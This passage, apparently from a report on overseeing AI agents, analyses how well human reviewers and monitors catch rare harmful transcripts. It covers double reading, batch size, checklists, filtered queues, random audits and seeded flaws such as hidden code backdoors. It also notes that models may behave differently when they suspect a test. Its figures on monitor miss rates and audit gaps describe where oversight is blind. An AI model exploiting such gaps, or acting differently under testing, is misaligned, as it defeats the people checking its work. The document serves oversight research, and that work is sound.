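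The extra images probably raised both the hit rate and false alarms, and the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. In a second experiment with blurry discs that looked more like tumors, hits and false alarms both rose and sensitivity was about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial but decided that they could not recommend one. In the first experiment, observers shown extra images took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in the double-reading condition. The extra images therefore added more time than their number suggests.

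Whether two reviewers should read the same transcripts depends on the purpose of the review. If each can read 100 transcripts and both read the same 100, they catch at most 91% of the harm in those 100. If they read different ones, they catch 70% of the harm in 200, which is about 1.5 times as many cases. Separate reading is therefore better for finding examples of harm in a large stream, while double reading is better when somebody must approve each item, such as a code change that could damage a critical system.

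Double reading also helps estimate how many harmful transcripts both reviewers missed. If each reviewer catches 140 and 98 of these are the same, the second reviewer caught 70% of what the first one caught. If the second reviewer also caught 70% of all harmful transcripts, there were 140/0.7, or 200. But this estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same cases. In the example with obvious and subtle transcripts, both reviewers would catch about 110 of the same transcripts, and the estimate would be about 177 instead of 200.

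### Delays, smaller batches, checklists and breaks

Making people search longer has a poor record of helping them find rare targets. In difficult searches, forcing people to wait before answering does not reduce misses. Becker and colleagues cite two studies in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. This did not make them search more thoroughly or reduce the low-prevalence effect. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect either.

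In the one close test, smaller batches didn't help either. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, split the items people had to search into two parts, separated in space or time, and this didn't counteract the effect. Splitting a batch leaves the overall share of harmful outputs unchanged and makes each batch less likely to contain one. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, about 1.6% of 16-picture grids contain a harmful picture, compared with 0.4% of four-picture grids. Smaller grids might still help reviewers see each picture properly, which the experiment didn't test.

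Changing the question had a larger effect. Taylor and colleagues asked people to choose the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. According to Becker and colleagues, this eliminated the low-prevalence effect. The drawback is that people choose something every time. If reviewers nominated the most suspicious output in every batch of 20, at a prevalence of one in 1,000, at least 98% of the nominations would be harmless. When Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked people to decide whether the item they had chosen was a target, the low-prevalence effect returned.

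No experiment appears to have tested whether checklists help people find rare harm in AI outputs, and the indirect evidence is mixed. A list could remind reviewers of harms they would otherwise ignore, much as broader instructions helped radiologists find the breast mass. It could also narrow their attention, as examples of cheating seem to have done to one AI monitor. A fair test would include harms that are not on the list.

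The evidence for shorter sessions is also indirect, because people who inspect things at their own pace don't always get worse over time. Becker and colleagues suggest using scattered test cases to show when a searcher needs a break. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 85% to 70%, a company would need about 120 test cases early in sessions and another 120 late in them. It could reach that number by pooling many reviewers, but it could hardly tell when a particular reviewer was tired.

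### Filtered queues and random audits

Filtering raises the share of real harmful cases in the queue without adding artificial ones. Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which are harmful, and flags 1,600.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,520 | 1 in 20 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,380 | 1 in 4,920 |

Reviewers who read only the flagged transcripts encounter harmful ones at 50 times the original prevalence, but they never see the other 20 harmful transcripts. The company can't tell from the queue how many it is missing, so it has to have people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

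Such an audit needs a large sample. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged transcripts, there is an 82% chance that none of them are harmful. By the rule of three, if none are, up to 0.3% of all unflagged transcripts, or about 295, could still be harmful. Even with 80 harmful transcripts known to be in the flagged pile, the monitor might have caught only 21% of the total. To show that it caught at least half, reviewers who never miss a harmful transcript would have to read about 3,700 unflagged ones and find none harmful, which would take about 300 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers who catch 70% of harmful transcripts would have to read about 5,300.

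Auditing the later filters requires reading far fewer transcripts. GovAI points out that these filters can discard transcripts that the monitor was right to flag. If a filter discards 800 of the 1,600 flagged transcripts and does no better than chance, one in 20 of the discarded transcripts will be harmful. A random sample of 60 discarded transcripts would then have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one.

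Seeds can test a filter with far less reading, because the company already knows which transcripts are harmful. But unlike a random sample, seeds can't include harms that nobody thought of. Samples chosen in other ways may also make a filter seem more reliable than it is. For example, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged, but GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

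### Proposals to publish the results

Two proposals from 2026 would have companies publish how well the whole process works. In one, a report for GovAI, a GovAI fellow recommends publishing the share of outputs that monitors read, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The fellow adds that the second and third figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

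Pistillo and colleagues, of Apollo Research, propose one measure that covers every stage. A company would plant flaws, such as code changes with hidden backdoors, throughout its agents' work and report the share that neither monitors nor people caught. They compare this to threat image projection and to a rule that American clinical laboratories must test samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside samples from real patients. They also propose planting flawed recommendations among the agents' proposals for major decisions, to see how often the people in charge reject the flawed ones. They want a US government task force to turn such measures into a reporting standard.

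The two approaches would reveal different things. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, of which 38 reach reviewers and 27 are caught. Pistillo and colleagues' measure gives a miss rate of 73%, the figure that matters to people outside the company. GovAI's measures show that 62 of the 73 missed flaws never reached a reviewer, and that reviewers caught 71% of the flaws they saw. With only 38 cases, the 95% interval for the reviewers' hit rate is about 54–85%.

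If the filters were stricter and only 4 of the 100 flaws reached reviewers, the company would learn almost nothing about the reviewers from the test. It would have to plant about 500 flaws for reviewers to see 20, or put some directly into the reviewers' queue.

Pistillo and colleagues caution that these tests probably overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A company that writes its own seeds also has a reason to make them easy, especially if it has to publish the score. Outside testers could write and place the seeds instead, much as TSA headquarters teams checked the results of airports' own tests.
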